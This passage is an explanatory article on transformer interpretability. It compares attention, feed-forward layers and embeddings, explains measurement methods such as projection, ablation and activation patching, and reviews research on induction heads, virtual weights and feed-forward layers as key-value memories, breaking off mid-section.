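# Attention, Feed-Forward Layers and Embeddings: Locating Facts and Grammar in Transformers by Component Type

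## The parts of a transformer and how their effects are measured

A transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of its input as a vector and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. It first appeared in 2017, in work on machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses some version of it. These models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, and nobody decides in advance what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do after training.

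Much of that work studies one type of component at a time. A researcher might ask whether the attention layers or the feed-forward layers hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or which of them makes a verb agree with its subject. To answer, the researcher needs to know what each component computes and how to measure how much the output depends on it.

### One prompt through the model

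Our example is the prompt "The capital of France is", with each of its five words treated as one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps of a transformer's computation in a form that suits this kind of analysis. The formulas here follow that paper's, without biases (constant vectors that most models add at each step) and, for now, without normalisation.

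The model begins by looking up a vector for each token. This vector is the token's embedding, and the embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$x_i = W_E\, t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single one at the vocabulary index of the $i$-th token, so the multiplication selects that token's column. This vector has $d$ entries, from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Some models add another vector that encodes the position, while others include position during the attention step. Either way, the lookup returns the same vector for "France" in every sentence.

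Next comes an attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working side by side. For each position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It then adds up transformed versions of the vectors at those positions:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The softmax function turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the table of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy part of the vector there to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

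The feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP, then acts on each position separately:

$$m(x)_i = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. A common choice is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Each hidden unit, or neuron, responds to its own row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and, when active, adds its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the output. A standard layer has $4d$ neurons.

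Neither layer replaces the vector it works on. The model adds the output of each to what was already there:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i, \qquad \text{then} \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + m(x)_i$$

This running vector is the residual stream. GPT-3 goes through the pair of steps 96 times. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

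$$\text{logits} = W_U\, x_{\text{last}}$$

A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and if all has gone well " Paris" comes out on top.

In this sequence the feed-forward layer sees a vector that already contains the output of the attention layer before it. Not every model works that way. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a family of models for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in which the two layers run in parallel on the same input:

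$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i + m(x)_i$$

A feed-forward layer in Pythia can use the output of attention from earlier blocks but not from its own. An experimenter testing whether attention affects a feed-forward layer needs to know whether the model runs the two in parallel, as Pythia does, or in sequence.

### Why researchers divide by component type

The parts are divided by what they can do. Only attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward layer can only transform the vector already at its own position, so if the vector at "is" contains anything about France, some attention head put it there. The embedding is a lookup table that gives each token a fixed vector regardless of context.

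Elhage and colleagues made this last point with a transformer that has no layers. It computes only $W_U W_E$, so at best it can predict which token usually follows the current one. Every full-size model also contains this product, as the direct path from the embedding to the output. There it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that no general rule of grammar covers. For the France prompt, the direct path from the last token reflects what tends to follow "is", and it would be identical if the prompt were about Italy.

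Each component's effect can also be measured separately because the model adds the components' outputs together. The final vector at the last position is the sum of the embedding, every attention head's output and every feed-forward layer's output. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ preserves sums, so each logit is also a sum with one term per component, although normalisation makes this slightly inexact. The logit for " Paris", for example, can be split into each component's contribution. This breakdown doesn't show how each component arrived at its output, which depends on what earlier components added to the residual stream.

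### How the parameters split

Feed-forward layers are also larger than attention layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the parameter count that most later work uses. Across all heads, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ each amount to a $d \times d$ matrix, so attention has $4d^2$ parameters per layer. The feed-forward matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ each have $d \times 4d$ entries, which adds $8d^2$. The total is $12d^2$ per layer, two thirds of it feed-forward.

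The formula is very accurate for models of the standard shape. For Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, which has 16 layers and $d = 2048$, it gives $12 \times 16 \times 2048^2 \approx 805.3$ million parameters outside the embedding and unembedding. Biderman and colleagues report 805.7 million, and the difference comes from biases and normalisation weights.

Newer models depart from the standard shape in ways that mostly enlarge the feed-forward share. One change is gating. A gated feed-forward layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, entry by entry, before the last matrix:

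$$m(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

SiLU is another smooth nonlinear function, and the whole layer is called SwiGLU. It has three matrices instead of the older layer's two, so Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count at $8d^2$. SwiGLU has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026), though not always with the reduced number of neurons. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) puts the usual number at 3.5 to 4 times $d$, which gives $10.5d^2$ to $12d^2$ parameters per layer. Meanwhile, attention now has fewer parameters in many models because several heads share one set of $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices.

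Mixture-of-experts models go much further by replacing one feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts. A small routing network picks a few experts for each token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. A parameter formula in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) can be used to compare two small models from that paper, one with ordinary gated layers and one with 27 experts in four of its nine layers. The comparison below also includes the Pythia model of the same size, with counts in millions of parameters.

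| Model of about one billion parameters | Embedding and unembedding | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, standard layers | about 200 | 268 | 537 |
| Gated layers, shared keys and values | 394 | 106 | 510 |
| Mixture of experts | 197 | 13 | 800 |

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of more realistic size, with 31.75 billion parameters. Based on the dimensions it gives, about 94% of those parameters are in experts. This share is on the high side because the model has an unusual design, with only six attention layers out of 52. Only 3.3 billion parameters are active for any one token.

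Embeddings usually make up a smaller share of the parameters as models grow. In the smallest Pythia model, about three quarters of the parameters are in the embedding and unembedding, compared with around 5% in the largest. But a large model can still have a large share of its parameters in embeddings. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model of 69 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of which are in lookup tables for short runs of tokens.

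Whether feed-forward layers make up most of the network depends on the model. A parameter count also measures only storage capacity, so it doesn't show how much a particular prediction depends on what is stored.

### Two other ways to divide a model

Some researchers divide the model by depth, treating everything up to a given layer, such as layer 12, as one unit and studying the residual stream at that point. This takes little compute, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting there and moving to finer units later. This approach can show the depth at which information appears at a token position, but not which kind of component produced it.

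The other alternative does not use the built-in parts at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from many of the field's main groups, argues that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. Single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to be spread over more than one layer. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions or neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, provided that few of them are active at once.

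If heads and feed-forward layers are the wrong units for analyzing a transformer, the better unit is a learned feature. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to rewrite a component's activity as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary. A transcoder uses such features to approximate how a layer turns its input into its output. The rewriting loses a good deal of information, though. When researchers replaced one set of GPT-4's internal values with a reconstruction from a 16-million-feature dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Heads and feed-forward layers, by contrast, are exact parts of the model, so laboratories studying the same model will agree on what they are.

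### Reading a component without changing it

Some measuring tools only look at the values inside a running model. Because logits are sums, the simplest of them multiplies a component's output $c$ by the unembedding. To see how far the component favours " Paris" over " Rome", take the rows of $W_U$ for those two tokens and compute

$$(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})\cdot c$$

The result is the component's direct effect on the difference between the two logits. The same projection applied to the whole residual stream partway through the model is called the logit lens, and it shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

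Projection takes little compute and needs no second run, but it captures only what a component adds directly to the output. A head that fetches "France" for later feed-forward layers to use may add nothing that points towards " Paris", so its projection is close to zero even though the model would not produce the answer without it. Projection misses the head's indirect effect, which reaches the output through later components. Sharkey and colleagues stress that no logit lens can measure this effect.

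Probing is the other reading tool. A researcher collects vectors from some point in the model, labels each one (singular or plural subject, European or Asian country) and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point in a form the classifier can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because probes can succeed on vectors that have no causal connection to the output. Probes also detect only the properties researchers choose to label. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes to generate hypotheses, then test them by intervening on the model.

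### Removing a component

Ablation is the bluntest intervention. The researcher overwrites a component's output and observes how the prediction changes. The replacement is usually zero, an average, or a resampled value. Zero is the easiest, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it has no special meaning inside a network, and if a layer always contributes a large constant, removing that constant leaves the rest of the model in an unusual state. Using the component's average output over many texts keeps the constant and removes what is specific to the prompt. Resampling uses the component's output on another input, which keeps the model closer to states that occur in normal use.

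A large drop after an ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the component in this context, but not that the component stores the fact. For example, zeroing all attention in the France prompt would cut the last position off from the word "France" and from every clue that a place name should follow. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes partly compensate for the ablated one, which researchers call self-repair.

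Projection and ablation can give different results for the same model, as this invented example shows. Suppose a model has one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer, and that on "The capital of France is" the logit for " Paris" is 4.0 higher than the logit for " Rome". Projection attributes 0.2 of this gap to the embedding, 1.1 to attention and 2.7 to the feed-forward layer.

Removing the attention output lowers the gap by 3.5, to 0.5. Attention's own contribution accounts for 1.1 of that loss, which is its direct effect. The other 2.4 is its indirect effect, which arises because the feed-forward layer uses information that attention moved from "France". Without that information, the layer's contribution drops from 2.7 to 0.3. Removing the feed-forward layer instead lowers the gap by 2.7, to 1.3. All of that effect is direct, because only the unembedding comes after the layer.

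| Invented example: gap of " Paris" over " Rome" | Feed-forward intact | Feed-forward removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention intact | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Attention removed | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two losses, 3.5 and 2.7, add up to 6.2, which is more than the full gap of 4.0, because the 2.4 that needs both layers is lost when either one is removed and so is counted twice. Attention's share of the answer depends on how it is measured, and is 28% by projection and 88% by ablation. Putting attention back into the model with both layers removed raises the gap by just 1.1, from 0.2 to 1.3. All of these are correct answers to different questions, so a claim that attention "accounts for" some percentage of a fact means little unless the reader knows which measurement was used.

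Unlike the example, real models normalise the vector before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the unembedding. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their spread and applies some learned weights. Elhage and colleagues showed that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The spread depends on the whole vector, and hence on every component. If removing the feed-forward layer shrank the spread at the last position by a fifth, the remaining 1.3 would become about 1.6, although attention and the embedding had done nothing different. One remedy is to use the spread from the intact run when computing the contributions. They then sum exactly, but the calculation is slightly artificial because it fixes a spread that would otherwise change. Paths through different layers are still hard to compare,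 since each has its own set of divisions.

### Copying values from one run to another

Activation patching is a more selective form of replacement. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal values, runs it on a second prompt for comparison, and then runs the second prompt again with one saved value copied in. If the source is "The capital of Italy is" and the second prompt is the one about France, a patch that moves the output from " Paris" towards " Rome" shows that the patched location carries information that differs between the prompts.

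Patching finds only components that contribute to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts call for a city, so patching does not reveal components that only determine that the answer is a city. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to separate questions that ablation does not distinguish. For "The Colosseum is in", a patch from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, a patch from the Italian translation traces the language of the prompt, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces which attribute the model retrieves. A result therefore holds for a specific pair of prompts, and a different pair may identify different components.

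The direction of the copy also matters. The clean prompt is the one whose answer is under study, and the other is the corrupted prompt. Copying corrupted values into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree. If a later component gives the right answer only when components A and B both supply correct input, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If correct input from either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect.

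When A and B are both required, a denoising patch to only one of them can leave the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, is therefore wrong in this case to say that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. A positive result can also mislead, because a late component in the clean run has already received everything the earlier ones computed. Restoring it can restore the answer even if it only passes the result along. Path patching partly solves this problem by letting a patched value reach only one chosen later component.

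Most such experiments report the difference between two logits, as the invented example did. Components add to logits, so a contribution of 2 changes a logit by the same amount whatever the other components do, but it can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still be misleading in a denoising run. The corrupted model favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

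A harder limit is that patching components one at a time doesn't show what happens when two change together. Researchers often assemble patching results into a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carry out a task, and then treat the effect measured for each part as a fixed property of that part. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines that step. If component A feeds component B, patching A shows what happens when B recomputes from the new input, while patching B shows what happens when A stays as it was. Neither experiment shows whether B would still have the same effect after A has changed. In the invented example, this is the cell with both layers removed, which no single ablation measures.

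They proved that the gap is substantial in simple idealised cases. When B's value is a straight-line function of A's and the candidate explanations are all cubic polynomials in the two values, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of explanations undetermined. With five components instead of two, the figure is 71.4%. The gap was less extreme in trained models. Across 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, every cubic candidate was at least partly visible under single patches, but in 171 of the runs the interaction they tested for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both components changed at once.

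Kadu and colleagues also measured the carry-over directly on one well-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". One head in this circuit steers a later head that copies the name to the output. Changing the earlier head, with the later head's output held fixed, altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Single-head measurements therefore seem safe to reuse, at least for that pair. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads did not settle whether other pairs behave differently.

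## Attention studied in models without feed-forward layers

Attention is easiest to analyse in a model that contains little else. For the 2021 paper that supplied the formulas above, Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers with zero, one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The models typically had 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 entries. They learned to predict text with embeddings and attention alone, whereas an ablation removes components from a model that has already been trained.

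Without feed-forward layers, softmax is the only nonlinear step left, apart from normalisation. With the attention patterns for a given text held fixed, every logit is a sum of contributions from the text's tokens, and the model's matrices determine each contribution.

The model with no layers has to represent its table of which token follows which as the product $W_U W_E$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that table has 2.5 billion entries. The two $768 \times 50{,}000$ matrices together contain only about 77 million numbers, so the model has to approximate the table and cannot set each entry separately.

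### One attention layer

Adding one attention layer gives each head a term for every token it can read from:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path again. The attention weights in the second term come from

$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(t_i^{\top} W_E^{\top} (W_Q^h)^{\top} W_K^h W_E\, t_j\big)$$

if we ignore position, which these models add inside the attention step. The four matrices of a head only ever appear in two pairs: the query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ for where the head looks, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for what it copies. Multiplying each by the embedding, or by the embedding and unembedding, turns it into a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. The query-key table gives the score that a head at "in" assigns to an earlier "keep".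 The output-value table gives the amount that full attention to "keep" would add to the logit of "mind".

Together the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens (an earlier token anywhere in the text, the current token, and the next one). "Keep … in" makes "mind" more likely. If "Israel" appears earlier in the text, "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

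Most of the heads copy. Their query-key tables favour tokens that could plausibly come next, and their output-value tables raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. One kind of copying arises because the same word can be tokenised in different ways. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". The researchers counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of each output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted mix of tokens raises its own logits, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads were copying. This is good evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

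Splitting a three-token pattern between two tables also produces errors. As an example with invented numbers, a head might give "keep" half its attention from both "in" and "at", while its output-value table adds 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay" when it attends fully to "keep". The head then adds 2 to the final word's score in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also in "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Neither table contains all three tokens, so this head cannot raise the scores for the correct phrases without also raising them for the incorrect ones. Other heads and the direct path can partly offset these errors. Such errors were common in the real weights.

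The tables don't fully determine what the model will do on a given text, because softmax divides attention among all the earlier tokens, so "keep" gets less if another token scores higher. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression, where each step is clear but there are too many numbers for anyone to hold in mind.

### Two layers and the induction head

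In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head through its query, key or value. In the model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the important connection was through the key, and it produced what they named induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit.

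Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token's embedding through its output-value matrix $P$. The vector at position $j$ then contains $W_E t_j + P\, W_E t_{j-1}$, so it carries information about both the current and previous tokens.

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches the current token, B? |
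|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 (current) | B | A | no |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token and its keys from the copied ones:

$$\text{score}_{5j} = \big(W_Q W_E\, t_5\big) \cdot \big(W_K\, P\, W_E\, t_{j-1}\big)$$

This score is high where the copied token is also B, which happens only at position 3. If the score is 6 there and 0 elsewhere, position 3 gets 99% of the attention. The head's output-value matrix then copies position 3's own token, C, which raises the logit of C.

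In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 would depend on the token C and its position, but not on the B before it. A head at the final B could favour C if the pair "B C" were common in the training text, but it would do so whether or not the pair had appeared in the current text. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one that can do the task. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues supported the same point experimentally in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the one before. One-layer models with this change improved sharply at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did. A standard transformer therefore needs the extra layer to get the previous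 token into the key.

The best behavioural evidence for the mechanism comes from a test in which Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the mechanism, since the matrices for matching and for copying both had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. A software bug had hidden some of the links between heads, and in the diagram corrected later, two of the induction heads also read from a head that covers the last several tokens. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism for the same behaviour, which finds the earlier copy of the current token, retrieves its position and moves one step forward.

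### What the missing layers cost

An attention-only analysis covers at most a third of the layer parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues expected theirs to cover less in practice, because many attention heads in full models exchange information with feed-forward layers. They called the omission of feed-forward layers a major weakness.

They did make a start on the missing part. In a one-layer model, the input to the feed-forward neurons expands just as the logits did:

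$$\text{neuron inputs}_i = W_{\text{in}} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_{\text{in}} W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

This gives how much each token excites or inhibits each neuron, either directly or through a head. $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives each neuron's effect on the logits. The nonlinear function between the two prevents multiplying straight through, so researchers have to work out what each neuron represents. They could not do this for most neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

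The link from "Israel" and "K" to "nes" is a small fact, and an attention-only model must store it in its heads and embeddings because it has no feed-forward layers. This shows that attention can store such a link. Determining whether heads in full models store or extract facts, and what role they play in grammar, requires experiments on those models.

### Induction heads in full models

Induction heads also appear in full models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They couldn't trace weights through the feed-forward layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Such heads formed in every model with more than one layer, usually in a short window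 early in training.

In the same window, the models got much better at in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to improve predictions without changing the parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured it by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, measured in nats. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, regardless of model size.

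"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The evidence is strongest for small attention-only models, where knocking out induction heads removed almost all of the measured in-context learning. For full-scale models, the paper had no ablations. It showed only that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, and gave some suggestive examples, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that attended to matching words across English, French and German sentences. The paper also raised the main alternative explanation, that other kinds of cooperation between heads might form at the same moment.

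Later ablations are evidence against the broad version of the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the example pairs, replaced each head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. Across 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, performance on tasks taught by ten examples depended mainly on function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads were kept. Otherwise, removing induction heads also removed some heads that did both jobs, which made induction look more important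 than it was.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. When the measure was how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, removing induction heads usually did more damage than removing function-vector heads, at least in the models above 345 million parameters. Natural text is full of repeated names and phrases, and a model that can copy them will predict late tokens better even if it learns nothing from a list of worked examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in models of about three billion parameters. It also reports that models that gained depth by duplicating layers during training, or by running one block of layers twice, relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

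Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads started as induction heads and speculated that induction helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how much that early phase matters. They trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than with normal training. On 34 tasks with answers that the model must produce rather than copy, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model, and it scored higher than the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%, when the examples never contained the right answer. The model still formed some weak induction heads, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind, but the results make a strong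 dependence on induction look unlikely.

The evidence is much firmer for copying itself. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while zeroing as many other heads had little effect. Models also need fewer copying heads when another component can copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component that formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The mechanism is also more flexible than the A B C A B example suggests. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can blend predictions from longer and shorter matches instead of copying from a single exact match.

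Feed-forward layers also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the feed-forward layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. The comparison isn't fair, since one head is a much smaller part of the model than a whole feed-forward layer. Still, a large effect from removing a head isn't evidence that the feed-forward layers contribute nothing.

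### Virtual weights in a model with a feed-forward layer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transformer that also includes a feed-forward layer but is small enough to examine weight by weight. It has one attention layer of four heads, one feed-forward layer, 2.9 million parameters, vectors of 256 entries and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It uses no normalisation, so the path formulas hold exactly.

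To avoid analyzing individual neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to approximate the feed-forward layer. Its matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ reads from the residual stream and $W_{\text{dec}}$ writes to it. A correction term accounts for the transcoder's errors. They then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. Each entry in the resulting tables is a virtual weight, the strength of a direct connection that the original model does not store as a separate number.

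| Connection | Product of matrices | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | $W_U W_E$ | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature | $W_{\text{enc}} W_E$ | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 16.8 |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{OV} W_E$ | 83.9 |
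| Attention score between two tokens or positions | $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ | 104.9 |

Here $W_E$ includes a column for each of the 1,024 positions. The total is 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters they come from, so training can't adjust them one at a time. Nearly 17 million weights from tokens to logits depend on about 2.1 million learned numbers, and a change that strengthens a useful connection also shifts others. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for the resulting connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

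The main example is the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When the three paths to the output are projected separately, the top token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feed-forward layer. All three are wrong, but the model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three paths.

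To sort useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues scored them in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities would move if the weight were gone. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. The probability matters a great deal. At a position where the source token is present, a weight of 4 towards a token with a one-in-a-million probability scores 0.000008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is ten thousand times as much.

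Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a weight is ablated, positive if the model gets worse without it. Unlike effectiveness, which has no sign, it shows whether a weight's influence is good or bad. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating helpfulness takes a lot of text. For most of their results, the researchers therefore measured only samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

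The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful. They pointed to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. The largest weights from a feature for the endings of French words pointed to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved those down but left some harmful weights near the top.

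A feature that fires on line breaks in blocks of computer code shows how attention and the direct path can combine to activate part of a feed-forward layer. Its largest positive inputs come from position, but the position signal arriving through attention almost exactly cancels the one arriving directly. The feature depends more on two inputs that can't be found by looking only at the largest positive weights. Attention supplies information about whether the surrounding text is code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from firing on them.

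Across the whole model, the most effective virtual weights were almost all helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss, which started at about 3.4 nats, by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07. Choosing which weights to delete by raw size instead raised the loss far more.

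The remaining virtual weights were still too numerous to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.43% of the virtual weights, but that is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better set of units than tokens and transcoder features would help, since the same computation can look dense in one description and sparse in another.

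A large virtual weight is a real part of the model's arithmetic, but it may connect things that never matter together. The older skip-trigram tables have the same problem, because searching them for their largest entries is the kind of reading that would have turned up "utions". The transcoder did not cause that example, since the path from "IN" to the logits doesn't pass through it. Checking against real text is the obvious safeguard, but Turner and colleagues say their two scores do not scale well to frontier models.

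## Feed-forward layers read as key-value memories

Turner, Wu and Batson put a transcoder in place of their model's feed-forward layer before they read any weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the neurons directly, in a trained model of ordinary design. They began by rearranging the layer's formula. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Then

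$$m(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

In this reading, $k_i$ is the neuron's key and $v_i$ is its value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds. Older memory networks use almost the same sum but apply a softmax across the keys, so giving one memory more weight leaves less for the others. Feed-forward layers don't have this constraint, and hundreds of neurons can be active at once.

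This is algebra and holds for any two-layer network, even one with random weights. Whether "memory" is a good description depends on what the trained keys match and what the values contain.

### What the keys match

The model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer had 4,096 neurons with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons at random from every layer. For each neuron, they computed its activity on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activity. One graduate student per neuron then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students labelled a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared a surface feature such as the last word, and semantic if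 they shared a topic.

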